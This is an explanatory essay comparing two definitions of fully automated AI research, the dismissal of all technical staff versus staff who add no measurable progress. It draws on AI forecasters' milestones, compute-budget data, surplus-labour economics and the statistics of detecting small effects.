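# When Is AI Research Fully Automated? Dismissing All Human Staff versus Human Staff Who Add Nothing

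## Background: the two tests and the work they apply to

AI research is the work of improving AI models, which involves finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training models and interpreting the results. At the companies that build the most capable models, a technical staff of researchers and engineers does this work with help from the AI systems they have already built. The research is fully automated when it no longer depends on the staff, and there are two tests for this. The *dismissal test* is met if the company could dismiss all its technical staff and its AI would keep improving. The *zero-contribution test* is met if the staff stay but make no measurable difference to how fast the AI improves.

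Published definitions often fit either test. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, define full automation as a state in which AI systems drive the entire process, which could describe a lab with or without human staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closer to distinguishing the two tests. They call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, and they note that people might keep their research jobs even then because of slow adoption or regulation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes that the field has no commonly agreed measure and that each developer reports different statistics.

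### What the technical staff do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the results. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would reason better if its training data contained more mathematics. The first activity is choosing this hypothesis over others. Designing the experiment includes writing and debugging code and collecting the extra data. Running it can be as simple as starting a program, or it can involve spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Analyzing the results usually leads to the next hypothesis.

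Toner and colleagues sort much the same work by job title. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, find the bugs, keep experiments from crashing and build simulated environments for training models. The jobs overlap a good deal, and people in both also talk to colleagues and read other people's work.

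*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a much finer list, dividing AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. One group of tasks is monitoring, which means watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. Some tasks on a list of this kind may exist only because people do the research, which makes the list awkward to use as a test for full automation. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises the key takeaways. AI systems with other ways of passing on results might never need one, so a company could lose its memo-writers without slowing down.

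Toner and colleagues exclude raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware and managing offices from the core of AI research, though companies need this work done. The people who do those jobs stay in place under both tests. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, insofar as it improves AI. The two tests are narrower and cover only the people inside an AI company who improve its models.

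### Experiment compute

Companies train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers make it useful, partly through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the flagship reasoning model, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Post-training took about nine of those days. The team ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because existing theory isn't good enough to predict which settings will work well.

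Those 56 days were a small part of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours, and that 82% of them went to development, meaning searches for good settings, comparisons with one component removed, and failed runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 3,534 training runs from the Kyutai laboratory's nine-month development of Moshi, a speech model. Design and tuning took 71% of the computing, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14% and the final models less than 4%.

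Both projects are small compared with those of the leading companies, but the pattern seems to hold at larger scales. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars, and the rest of the budgets includes some work that is not quite experimentation, such as generating artificial training data.

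*Experiment compute* is the computing power available for running experiments. It bears on both tests because a researcher's value depends on how much of it is available. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as the output of two inputs, research compute and cognitive labour. If the two are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer chips. If they are complements, the scarcer input limits research, and a company with too few chips gains little from another researcher, whether a person or a program. Staff at such a company could look dispensable simply because they are waiting for compute.

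The AI systems doing the research also need chips to run on, so Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment compute separately from the compute that runs those systems.

### What "rate of progress" can mean

Both tests depend on how fast a company's AI improves, which has no single unit of measurement. The most direct measure is the score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses "relevant benchmarks" in the version of the dismissal test on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Because a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, Epoch AI combines many into a single index with abstract units. When Cotra described the index at the start of 2026, it combined 37 benchmarks and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. A slowdown of a quarter would reduce that to about 11.6 points a year.

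Another measure is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Their simplest example uses the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match that performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying efficiency by the computing power in use gives *effective compute*, which rises when a company finds better methods or buys more chips.

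A third candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Using pretraining loss can therefore change the verdict. If the only people still useful at a company all worked on reinforcement learning, their departure would not affect pretraining loss but might greatly reduce benchmark scores.

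### The two tests in symbols

*V(h, a)* is the rate of progress at a company with *h* human researchers and AI systems *a*. The supply of computing power is fixed, so any difference between two values of *V* must come from the people or the AI. *V(0, a)* is the rate with the same AI systems and no human researchers.

- **Dismissal test:** *V(0, a)* is a large enough share of *V(h, a)*.
- **Zero-contribution test:** with all *h* people still at work, *V(h, a) − V(0, a)* is too small to measure.

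The share that counts as "large enough" is a choice. Cotra requires a slowdown of less than 25%, or *V(0, a) > 0.75 × V(h, a)*.

Both tests are needed, even though they use the same two quantities. An invented company with 40 researchers shows why. (Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a similar method, comparing hypothetical AI companies with the same computing power but different workforces.) The table gives the invented company's rate of progress with various numbers of researchers present in two different years, with the full-staff rate set to 100 in each year.

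| Researchers present | Rate in year 1 | Rate in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 39 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 82 |
| 0 | 10 | 80 |

In year 1 the AI systems do nearly everything, but they are poor at judging which large experiments should get the chips. Any four of the 40 researchers can make those decisions, and the other 36 have nothing useful to do. By year 3 the AI systems judge well enough to continue without people, though each person still improves the work slightly.

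In year 1, the company could hardly do without all its researchers, since progress would fall to a tenth of its speed. In year 3 it could, if its managers accept losing a fifth of its progress, and it would pass the dismissal test as Cotra words it. It would fail the zero-contribution test that same year, because the researchers still add 20 points out of 100. The zero-contribution result for year 1 depends on whether the test is applied to one researcher or to all 40.

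Economists call the first of these the *marginal product* of an input, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it with everything else held fixed. In year 1 the marginal product of a researcher is zero, because 39 people achieve exactly what 40 do. The *group contribution* is the output that would be lost if all the researchers left at once, and in year 1 that is 90 points. A manager who noticed that work never slowed when someone went on holiday, and concluded that the researchers as a group added nothing, would be badly wrong. The zero-contribution test requires the group contribution to be zero, but a company that keeps its staff mostly observes marginal products, because people usually leave one at a time.

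Even if no employee is idle, losing all staff at once can slow progress by more than the sum of the slowdowns from losing each person alone. Tadepalli's model, like many in the economics of innovation, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that doubling research effort less than doubles progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with no AI help progresses at a speed proportional to the square root of its headcount. Going from 40 researchers to 39 reduces its speed by about 1.3%. Forty such losses add up to roughly half its speed, but progress would stop if all 40 people left together.

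In Year 3, each researcher contributes half a percent of the company's speed, which is too little to detect because research progress varies so much from month to month. Studying the staff one by one would therefore show no measurable contribution from any of them, even though together they supply a fifth of the company's speed.

### Why the wording matters

A loose definition of automated research causes the most trouble for people who expect it soon. Cotra writes in a later post on Planned Obsolescence that when a forecast is only a few years off, a different definition of powerful AI can "easily double or triple" the median, the time by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If one milestone is two years away and a stricter one takes another two to four years, the second forecast is two to three times as long as the first, though the forecaster's beliefs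 about the technology are the same in both.

Forecasters use different wordings. Cotra's threshold is a slowdown of less than 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), takes full automation to mean that firing all the humans would slow things down by only about 5%, and he gives somewhat higher probabilities for a weaker milestone. They also remove different people. Cotra removes the "members of technical staff", while Greenblatt's weaker milestone covers everyone at the company who can program or has done machine-learning research. Under Cotra's wording, a chief executive who used to train models could stay and keep steering the research, which also makes her version easier to pass.

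Such definitions are also used outside forecasting. AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to their models' capabilities, and some of the thresholds in them concern automated research. Chan and colleagues intend their metrics for these companies and for policymakers deciding what developers should have to report. The report by Toner and colleagues came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to the report, participants easily talked past each other because they pictured the course of automation differently.

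## The dismissal test: removing all human researchers

In January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence. Near-full automation of AI research was among the milestones she thought unlikely. Under her definition, it would be reached if the AI company in the lead on 31 December could have "fired all its members of technical staff" and seen its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks fall by less than 25%. She called the figure pretty arbitrary, since a smaller one would make the milestone harder to reach.

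At the time she believed that progress without the staff would "basically grind to a halt". In a later post on Planned Obsolescence she said this would happen within weeks of the staff leaving, but added that it was not entirely obvious. She thought tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), all writing terrible code, might still advance AI research a little over a period of years. She also admitted that much of her definition could be more precise. To apply it, one would have to decide who leaves, how the AI systems may prepare, whether other companies keep their researchers, and how long to track progress afterwards.

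### Who leaves

Cotra's wording covers anyone with the job title "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to both researchers and engineers. Greenblatt's weaker milestone on the Redwood Research blog is based on skill instead. A product manager who can write code would therefore keep her job under Cotra's wording but lose it under Greenblatt's. An executive who has never programmed would stay under both, and might still decide which of two expensive training runs gets the chips. He adds little if he accepts what the AI systems recommend, but if he chooses better than they would, the company still depends on human research judgment.

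It seems better to define researchers by the work they do than by their title or training. Anyone whose decisions shape how the research is done would leave. The board could still ask for a model that is cheaper to run or better at medicine, as a customer might, but it couldn't choose the training method.

Data contractors are harder to classify. AI companies pay outside experts to write examples and exercises for their models. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, a three-year-old supplier of these contractors, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make AI models. Mercor's contractors are not on those companies' technical staff, so under Cotra's wording they would keep working after the dismissal.

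That makes the test much easier only if progress relies heavily on them. Greenblatt and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed about this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode (summer 2026). Patel thinks human expert data underlies most of today's progress, and that developers would have found it very hard to make the models of 2022 better at coding without it. Greenblatt thinks the exercises have improved mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and now use AI to build them. He guessed that companies spend ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only about 1.5% of it.

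Patel is right that a small share of spending doesn't make an input dispensable. Greenblatt suggested a more direct comparison, in which a current model builds one post-training programme with today's methods and hardly any human experts, and another with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects today's methods to do quite well with few experts. If he is wrong, a company could pass the dismissal test while thousands of outsiders supplied the judgment its AI systems lacked.

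A company could also cheat by dismissing its staff and hiring them back through a contractor. To rule this out, the company would have to buy no more outside research work after the dismissal than before. A stricter version of the test would allow no such purchases.

The company keeps its chip suppliers, because the test assumes a fixed supply of computing power. But a supplier's engineers who repaired the company's training code would be doing AI research, so the company would have to manage without them too.

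### Preparation and compute

Before the dismissal, many of the AI systems work as assistants. They wait for instructions, need permission to start a large training run, and hand their results to a person who decides what to do next. If the staff disappeared overnight and nothing else changed, many of these systems would finish their current task and stop. They would stop because the lab's procedures require a person at these steps, so we would learn little about whether the systems could do the research.

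For this reason forecasters often allow some preparation. Cotra imagines giant teams of AI agents taking the staff's place. For a broader milestone that covers factories and mines as well as research, Greenblatt allows a brief adaptation period during which the AI itself doesn't improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a group that studies AI timelines, gives the AI systems in its broadest milestones the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

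Much of the preparation would consist of organising the agents. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra describes one possible arrangement, in which manager AIs divide a long project into pieces, other AIs each complete a piece, and all of them keep such good records that no single agent has to understand the whole. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and can write far more documentation than a human team would.

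It matters who prepares for the dismissal. If the departing researchers spent three months writing down what they know and designing the agents' procedures, the company would still rely on their work for some time after they left. A stricter test would leave the preparation to the AI systems and have the staff only hand over passwords and permissions.

The AI systems also need a compute budget, and the AI Futures Project sets one for each of its milestones. Its Automated Coder, which can replace all of a company's human coders, may use 5% of the company's compute. Its Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the researchers as well, gets 1% for *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Coding gets the larger budget because people currently spend more labour on it than on choosing experiments.

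Without a limit of this kind, two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on equally able AI systems. Imagine a company with 100 units of research compute, of which 10 run its AI assistants and 90 run experiments. After the dismissal, the AI systems must also do the planning and checking, so they need more compute to run. Suppose for simplicity that they choose experiments as well as the staff did and that progress is proportional to the compute left for experiments. If the AI systems need 30 units, 70 remain for experiments and progress slows by 22%, so the company passes by Cotra's definition. If they need 40 units, progress slows by 33% and the company fails.

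The company might make up for the lost staff by diverting chips that normally serve its customers, or by spending the saved salaries on more chips. Either would give research more computing power just as the staff left, so the comparison would no longer isolate the staff's contribution.

### One company or every company

Cotra's definition removes only the leading company's staff. Researchers at rival companies and universities would keep publishing papers and releasing models, and the leader's AI systems could study both. In her later post, she goes further and imagines a magical ban on any human doing AI research or engineering.

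The result could depend on whether one company dismisses its researchers or every company and university does. Say 60% of a company's progress comes from its own research and 40% from outside ideas. After the company dismisses its researchers, its AI systems do its research at 60% of the old speed, which contributes 36 points out of 100. Outside ideas still contribute 40, so the total is 76 and the company narrowly passes. Now suppose every other company and university also dismisses its researchers, and their AI systems are just as good. The outside contribution falls from 40 to 24, the total is 60, and the same AI systems fail by a wide margin.

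A company that trails the leader could pass the test more easily because it has more to copy, so Cotra removes some of this advantage by choosing the leading company. A real dismissal would also send hundreds of experienced people to competitors, where they would keep having ideas, some of which would reach the company that dismissed them. This may not matter for a forecast about one company's need for staff. But testing whether AI research as a whole could continue without people would require human researchers everywhere to stop.

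### How long to watch

A month is too short to measure the effect. A 25% slowdown would reduce the monthly gain on Epoch AI's combined index from about 1.3 points to just under 1 point. A given month may also bring no new model to measure. Cotra says Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which was quick.

The measurements are uncertain. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, estimated that Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

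Even with perfect measurements, a month without staff would prove little, because the AI systems would be finishing plans that people had made. Suppose a company's AI systems carry out plans as well as its staff do, but make only 40% as much progress when the plans are their own. On 1 January the company dismisses everyone. The staff leave behind a half-finished training run, a queue of experiments and a design for the next model. This work keeps the AI systems fully occupied until the end of February and then gradually runs out. In the table, the rate of progress before the dismissal is set at 100.

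| Months | Share of work that follows people's plans | Rate of progress | Average rate since 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| March–April | 75% | 85 | 92.5 |
| May–June | 50% | 70 | 85 |
| July–August | 25% | 55 | 77.5 |
| September–October | 0% | 40 | 70 |
| November–December | 0% | 40 | 65 |

An observer who checked at the end of January would find no slowdown. At the end of August the average slowdown would be 22.5%, and the company would still pass. By the end of October the average would be 30%, and the company would have failed. The AI systems on their own actually work 60% more slowly than the company did with its staff, which is twice the October average. The problem would show up in benchmark scores even later, because a model released in June reflects research from the previous winter.

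One remedy is to start measuring only when the inherited plans have run out, which in the example would give the right answer from September onwards. It is hard to know how long such plans would last at a real company. A trial would miss much of what researchers do if it ended before the AI systems had taken at least one model from their own first idea to a finished version.

It could also miss the rarest decisions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that success in AI research is probably hardest to verify for decisions about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. Three months might go by without such a decision.

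Watching for longer also causes problems. The AI systems would train their successors, so by the following January the company would depend on different systems from the ones it started with. If progress recovered, the new systems would be responsible, and the old ones would still have failed the test. The managers would also have no identical company that kept its staff to compare against, so they would have to guess how fast research would have gone with the staff, probably by extending an earlier trend.

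### The people who set the goals

Cotra imagines that in a company that meets her definition, human researchers give broad goals to teams of thousands of AI agents, which then run dozens of experiments across hundreds of GPUs without further help. Each goal, such as developing optimization algorithms that learn from less data, would amount to several person-years of work. But somebody who can tell that this is the right goal to pursue is a researcher, and her definition has the company fire its researchers.

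The picture and the definition are compatible if the picture shows the company before anyone leaves. The dismissal is hypothetical, so a company that has just become able to pass the test still has human researchers setting goals. Passing then means the AI systems could set goals nearly as well themselves. Cotra's later wording on Planned Obsolescence supports this reading, since she describes AIs doing all the research ideation and implementation with "no humans necessary".

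If the goal-setters instead kept their jobs through the dismissal, the test would be much easier to pass, because they would still be exercising a large part of the company's research taste. A thousand agents, each as fast as one researcher, could complete ten person-years of work in under four days if the work divided perfectly. Waiting for experiments to finish might stretch this to weeks or months, but the company would still need a steady supply of new goals from them.

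A little human direction can make a large difference. After running AI agents on large software projects, Greenblatt wrote on the Redwood Research blog that he would expect 15 minutes of tips a day from a person to help them a lot. So the people who set the goals must be dismissed too. A company that can dismiss everyone except them has met a weaker criterion, which allows a small remaining staff.

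### Why no company will run the test in time

A company that would only just pass the dismissal test would have little reason to actually dismiss its staff. If dismissing them slowed progress by 24%, after a year the company would be almost three months behind where it would otherwise have been, enough to erase a smaller lead over competitors. The dismissals would also be hard to reverse once competitors had hired the best people. Staff also check the AI systems' work, so a company that didn't fully trust its AI might keep them for that reason alone.

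Cotra makes a similar point about an earlier stage, when AI systems can barely make any progress by themselves. Nobody would bother to hand research over to them then, so it would be hard to notice that they had reached that stage. The same probably applies at 25%. Companies might dismiss their researchers only when they would lose nothing by it, and the AI systems could have passed Cotra's test months or years before that.

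Partial trials are more realistic. A company with ten research teams could move one of them, such as the team that makes training code run faster, to other work for a quarter and leave AI agents in charge. If the agents got stuck, or broke more than they improved, this would be strong evidence that the company would fail the full test, because the agents had failed even with nine teams of people still around to help.

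Success would be much weaker evidence, because researchers on the other teams would still report faults, answer the agents' questions and tell them which part of the code to work on next. The agents might also be able to follow the absent team's plans for most of the quarter. The result would also depend on which team was removed. Faster code is relatively easy to check, and Greenblatt found that AI agents do best where they can easily test their own work and keep trying until it improves. A team that decides what goes into the next big training run has no such test. The company couldn't simply repeat the trial with each team in turn and add up the results, because nine other teams would cover for the missing one each time.

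A sealed branch would be a better trial. The company would give a group of AI agents a tenth of its research compute and a copy of its code, and forbid all contact with the staff for a year. A group of researchers with the usual AI help would get another tenth and the same starting point. The agents would have no help from colleagues and would have to keep working after any inherited plans ran out. The company could also compare the two groups' results, which it couldn't do after a full dismissal. The main weakness is that a tenth of the compute is too little for the company's largest experiments, so the agents would never face the decisions that Greenblatt thinks are hardest to verify.

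People outside the company might not hear about such a trial, especially if it went badly. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from the companies.

### Self-sufficient AI

A company that passed the strictest version of the dismissal test would still depend on many people at other companies to make its chips, run its power stations and repair its cooling systems. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a milestone that removes these people too. AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems would keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

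The AIs could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the existing chips. Eventually they would have to operate robots that mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house the chips and power plants to run them. Cotra and Lee discuss how far away this is in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. Technical staff at AI companies can be only a tiny fraction of them.

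A dismissal test can also allow three months for reorganisation, whereas the sudden plague used to test self-sufficiency would give no notice. If AI systems could run power plants but people had kept those jobs, the AI systems might not get enough robots into place before the electricity failed. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on how widely people have already deployed AI, which Cotra considers an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future.

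The journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra's opponent in the discussion, raises a problem that applies to both milestones. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He argues that the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that sufficiently intelligent systems could recover the rest by reading and trial and error.

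An AI company's researchers also have tacit knowledge, such as why last year's training run failed. But code and experiment logs record much of their work, and AI systems can read these, so dismissing the researchers would probably cause a less severe loss of knowledge than dismissing the staff of a chip factory.

In principle, AI could be self-sufficient and still fail the dismissal test, since Cotra's definition requires a growing population of AI systems but no minimum rate of improvement. She doesn't expect this to happen, because systems that could run an entire industrial economy could probably train better successors quickly. AI is much more likely to pass the test without being self-sufficient, able to do all the research while people still build and power the machines.

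Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robots: whether mechanical hands can match human ones, how often the machines break down, and how quickly factories can build millions of them. An AI company doesn't need such robots to replace its researchers, so someone who shares Lee's doubts about them could still expect a company to pass the dismissal test within a few years.

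## The zero-contribution test: researchers who stay but add nothing

A company could meet the zero-contribution test while its researchers still come in, read the overnight results and argue about what to run next, as long as the AI improves exactly as fast as it would if they stayed at home. An observer might notice nothing odd, and the researchers could be busy all day and sincerely believe they were helping.

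The test needs a definition of adding nothing. Economists worked on the same problem from the 1950s onwards, because many of them thought that farms in poor countries had so many workers that some could leave for factories without reducing the harvest. The dispute over this *surplus labour* lasted decades, partly because the two sides meant different things by a worker who adds nothing.

### Surplus workers and surplus hours

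Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, argued that in countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica the marginal product of labour was "negligible, zero, or even negative" in large parts of the economy. A family's plot might be so small that if some members took other jobs, the rest could farm it just as well. Dockers, porters and jobbing gardeners were often so numerous that half could have left without reducing output.

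He also described people who earned a wage but contributed almost nothing. Businesses employed messengers who sat outside office doors, and rich households kept servants because their social standing required it. Even in a severe slump, people expected employers to keep their workers, who had no other income. An AI company might keep its researchers for similar reasons, such as loyalty, its reputation with investors, or fear that a competitor would hire them. A large payroll is therefore weak evidence that the staff still contribute.

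Lewis's argument required only that new factories could find as many workers as they wanted at a subsistence wage, so it didn't matter to him whether the marginal product was zero or negligible. The difference matters more for AI research, where many negligible contributions can add up to a large one, as they did at the invented company in year 3.

He also remarked in passing that the family members who stayed on the farm would have to work harder. This extra work is central to Sen (1966), in *Peasants and Dualism with or without Surplus Labor*. As Mohajan (2016), in *Amartya Sen’s Peasant Economies*, sets out the model, each family shares its income equally among all its members and its work equally among those who can work. The family keeps working until one more hour is no longer worth the effort, which happens when

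*marginal product of an hour = burden of one more hour ÷ value of one more unit of income.*

The right-hand side is what Sen called the real cost of labour. Suppose five people each work six hours a day on a farm, and two of them leave. The other three can still put in the same total of 30 hours if they work ten hours each. They will do so if the real cost of labour stays the same, so that the tenth hour is no harder to justify than the sixth was, and the harvest then doesn't change. If the longer day exhausts them, they may stop at nine hours each, and the harvest shrinks a little.

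In both cases another hour of work would have produced more grain. The family could spare two workers only because the others made up their hours.

The same thing can happen in a research team. If two of five people leave and the other three work evenings, progress may not slow, and a manager might conclude that the two who left had added nothing. But if all five left, nobody would be there to work the extra hours. AI systems can also take over the missing work. That is a fair result if they do it within the compute they already had, but if they need chips that would have run experiments, the company runs fewer experiments because of the departures.

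The gain from one more hour of work is therefore a separate quantity from a researcher's marginal product, which holds everyone else's hours fixed, and from the group contribution, where nobody is left to cover. An extra hour can add nothing even when the group contribution is large. For example, a team waiting for an experiment to finish gains nothing from working late, even if it is the only team that can interpret the results.

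### What influenza did to the harvest

The economist Theodore Schultz thought Lewis was wrong about Indian farms, and in 1964 he used the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 to test Lewis's theory. *Why Revisit the 1918–20 Influenza Pandemic?* reviews his study and the replies to it. The disease killed people but left land and farm animals untouched, so it looked like an experiment that removed only labour. In the ten provinces Schultz examined, it reduced the agricultural workforce by about 8%. If those workers had been surplus, the survivors should have sown as much land as before. But the sown area fell from 265 million acres in 1916–17 to 228 million in 1918–19, and Schultz concluded that no part of the workforce had a marginal product of zero.

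However, much of the 14% fall in acreage probably had causes other than the deaths. Schultz believed that losing 1% of farm labour would reduce output by about 0.4%, so the deaths alone should have reduced it by around 3%. The monsoon of 1918 also failed across much of India, and many influenza survivors were too weak to work normally.

Sen objected in 1967 that Lewis's theory concerns families that each send away a member they can spare, whereas influenza might kill every adult in one house and nobody next door. He also argued that Schultz had measured the effect too soon, before the survivors had time to take over the empty land. Donaldson and Keniston gave Sen some support in 2016, when they found that Indian survivors quickly brought the extra land into use with no decrease in yields.

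On Java the death rate doubled in 1918, yet farmers planted more rice and other smallholder crops in 1919 than in 1917. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Zwart found in 2021 that food production had held up because workers and land moved out of sugar to prevent a famine. The island lost sugar output instead, so the larger food plantings don't show that it had surplus labour.

Departures from an AI company would be hard to interpret for the same reasons. If 8% of the staff left in a month, they might include the only three people who understood how the company prepares its training data. Progress would then drop sharply, even if most of the remaining staff were surplus. Or managers might fill the gaps with engineers who run the company's products. Research would then continue at full speed while customers waited longer for fixes, much as Java maintained its rice production but lost sugar production.

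A more recent experiment avoids some of these problems. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, offered month-long outside jobs in Indian villages, which took 24% of the labour force out of the local market. In the lean months, local wages and total employment didn't change, because other villagers took up the vacant work. In the peak months, wages rose at once and local employment fell. The study measured jobs and pay, not harvests, so it doesn't directly test Lewis's claim. But it shows that the same village can have many spare workers in one month and none in another.

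Researchers' workload also varies over the year. Staff may have little to do while a large model trains, then have a few weeks to decide how to design the next one. A company that tested its staff's contribution only in the quiet months could wrongly conclude that they added nothing over the whole year. Breza and colleagues also found that at least 24% of self-employment among casual workers in the lean months occurred because people couldn't find jobs. Those workers weren't visibly idle, and researchers with nothing useful to do would probably keep busy too.

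### Too small to detect

The zero-contribution test is met when human researchers make no measurable difference to progress, but in AI research even fairly large differences may be hard to measure. In an ideal trial, one group of companies would have AI systems and human researchers, and the other would have the same AI systems and no researchers. Each company's progress over one quarter would count as one observation. Suppose that quarterly progress has a standard deviation of 10%, because discoveries and model releases come irregularly, and that the researchers make progress 3% faster.

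The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of observations in each arm is then

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 3)² ≈ 174.*

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With five companies in each arm, the trial would take almost nine years, and by then the AI systems would be very different from those at the start. Because the effect is squared in the formula, smaller contributions quickly become impractical to detect.

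| True contribution of the staff | Company-quarters in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 5% | 63 |
| 3% | 174 |
| 1% | about 1,570 |
| 0.5% | about 6,280 |

The last row is one researcher's contribution at the invented company in year 3. The whole group contributed 20%, which five or six quarters in each arm would be enough to detect.

The calculation assumes that quarters are independent. If a good idea speeds up a company's work for a year, those four quarters provide less information than four independent observations, and the trial must run even longer. But a company could reduce the noise by running both arms internally, with the same code and chips. Halving the standard deviation to 5% would reduce the requirement from 174 quarters to about 44. The company could also randomly assign hundreds of small projects to either AI agents alone or agents with a human colleague. That would be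 much quicker, but it would leave out the few large decisions where people may matter most.

If the company ran the original trial for ten quarters in each arm and found no difference at all, the 95% confidence interval would still extend almost nine percentage points either side of zero. The staff might be adding 8%, or slowing the work by 8%, without the trial detecting it. A company with erratic progress and poor records would therefore pass a test of "no measurable difference" more easily than a careful company with equally capable AI.

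A better wording would set a threshold and require evidence that the staff contribute less than that. To rule out a contribution of 5%, the company would need about 31 quarters in each arm, even if the measured difference were exactly zero. That is still a lot of data, but the company would have to collect it before it could claim to pass.

A company can also be right to keep paying researchers even if it may never be able to prove that they make a difference. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on research, and its human staff speed up progress by 3%. If that speedup is worth 3% of the budget, the staff are worth $300 million a year, enough to pay 300 people a million dollars each.

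### What happens when people join a capable AI

Most experiments on AI and productivity test whether people work better with an AI tool. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described one such trial by METR, which found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. She didn't expect that to remain true. The zero-contribution test instead compares AI alone with the same AI plus people.

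Chess has the longest record of comparing human-machine teams with machines alone. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, human players could still improve on a chess program's play. An online tournament in 2005 let people use any computers they liked. According to Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They beat grandmasters and opponents with more powerful hardware because they were good at deciding which positions each program should examine more deeply.

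Their contribution resembled research taste, since they chose where to use a limited amount of computing. It ended as the programs became better at directing their own search. Programs now play so far above any human that overruling one is usually a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, the great majority of games end in draws.

The draws make it hard to tell whether people still add anything there. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a player who slightly improves the program's choices will get nearly the same results as one who only copies them. Similarly, a benchmark that models have almost solved would make it hard to detect what the staff contribute to AI research.

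AI research is much less well defined than chess, which is a single game with fixed rules. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

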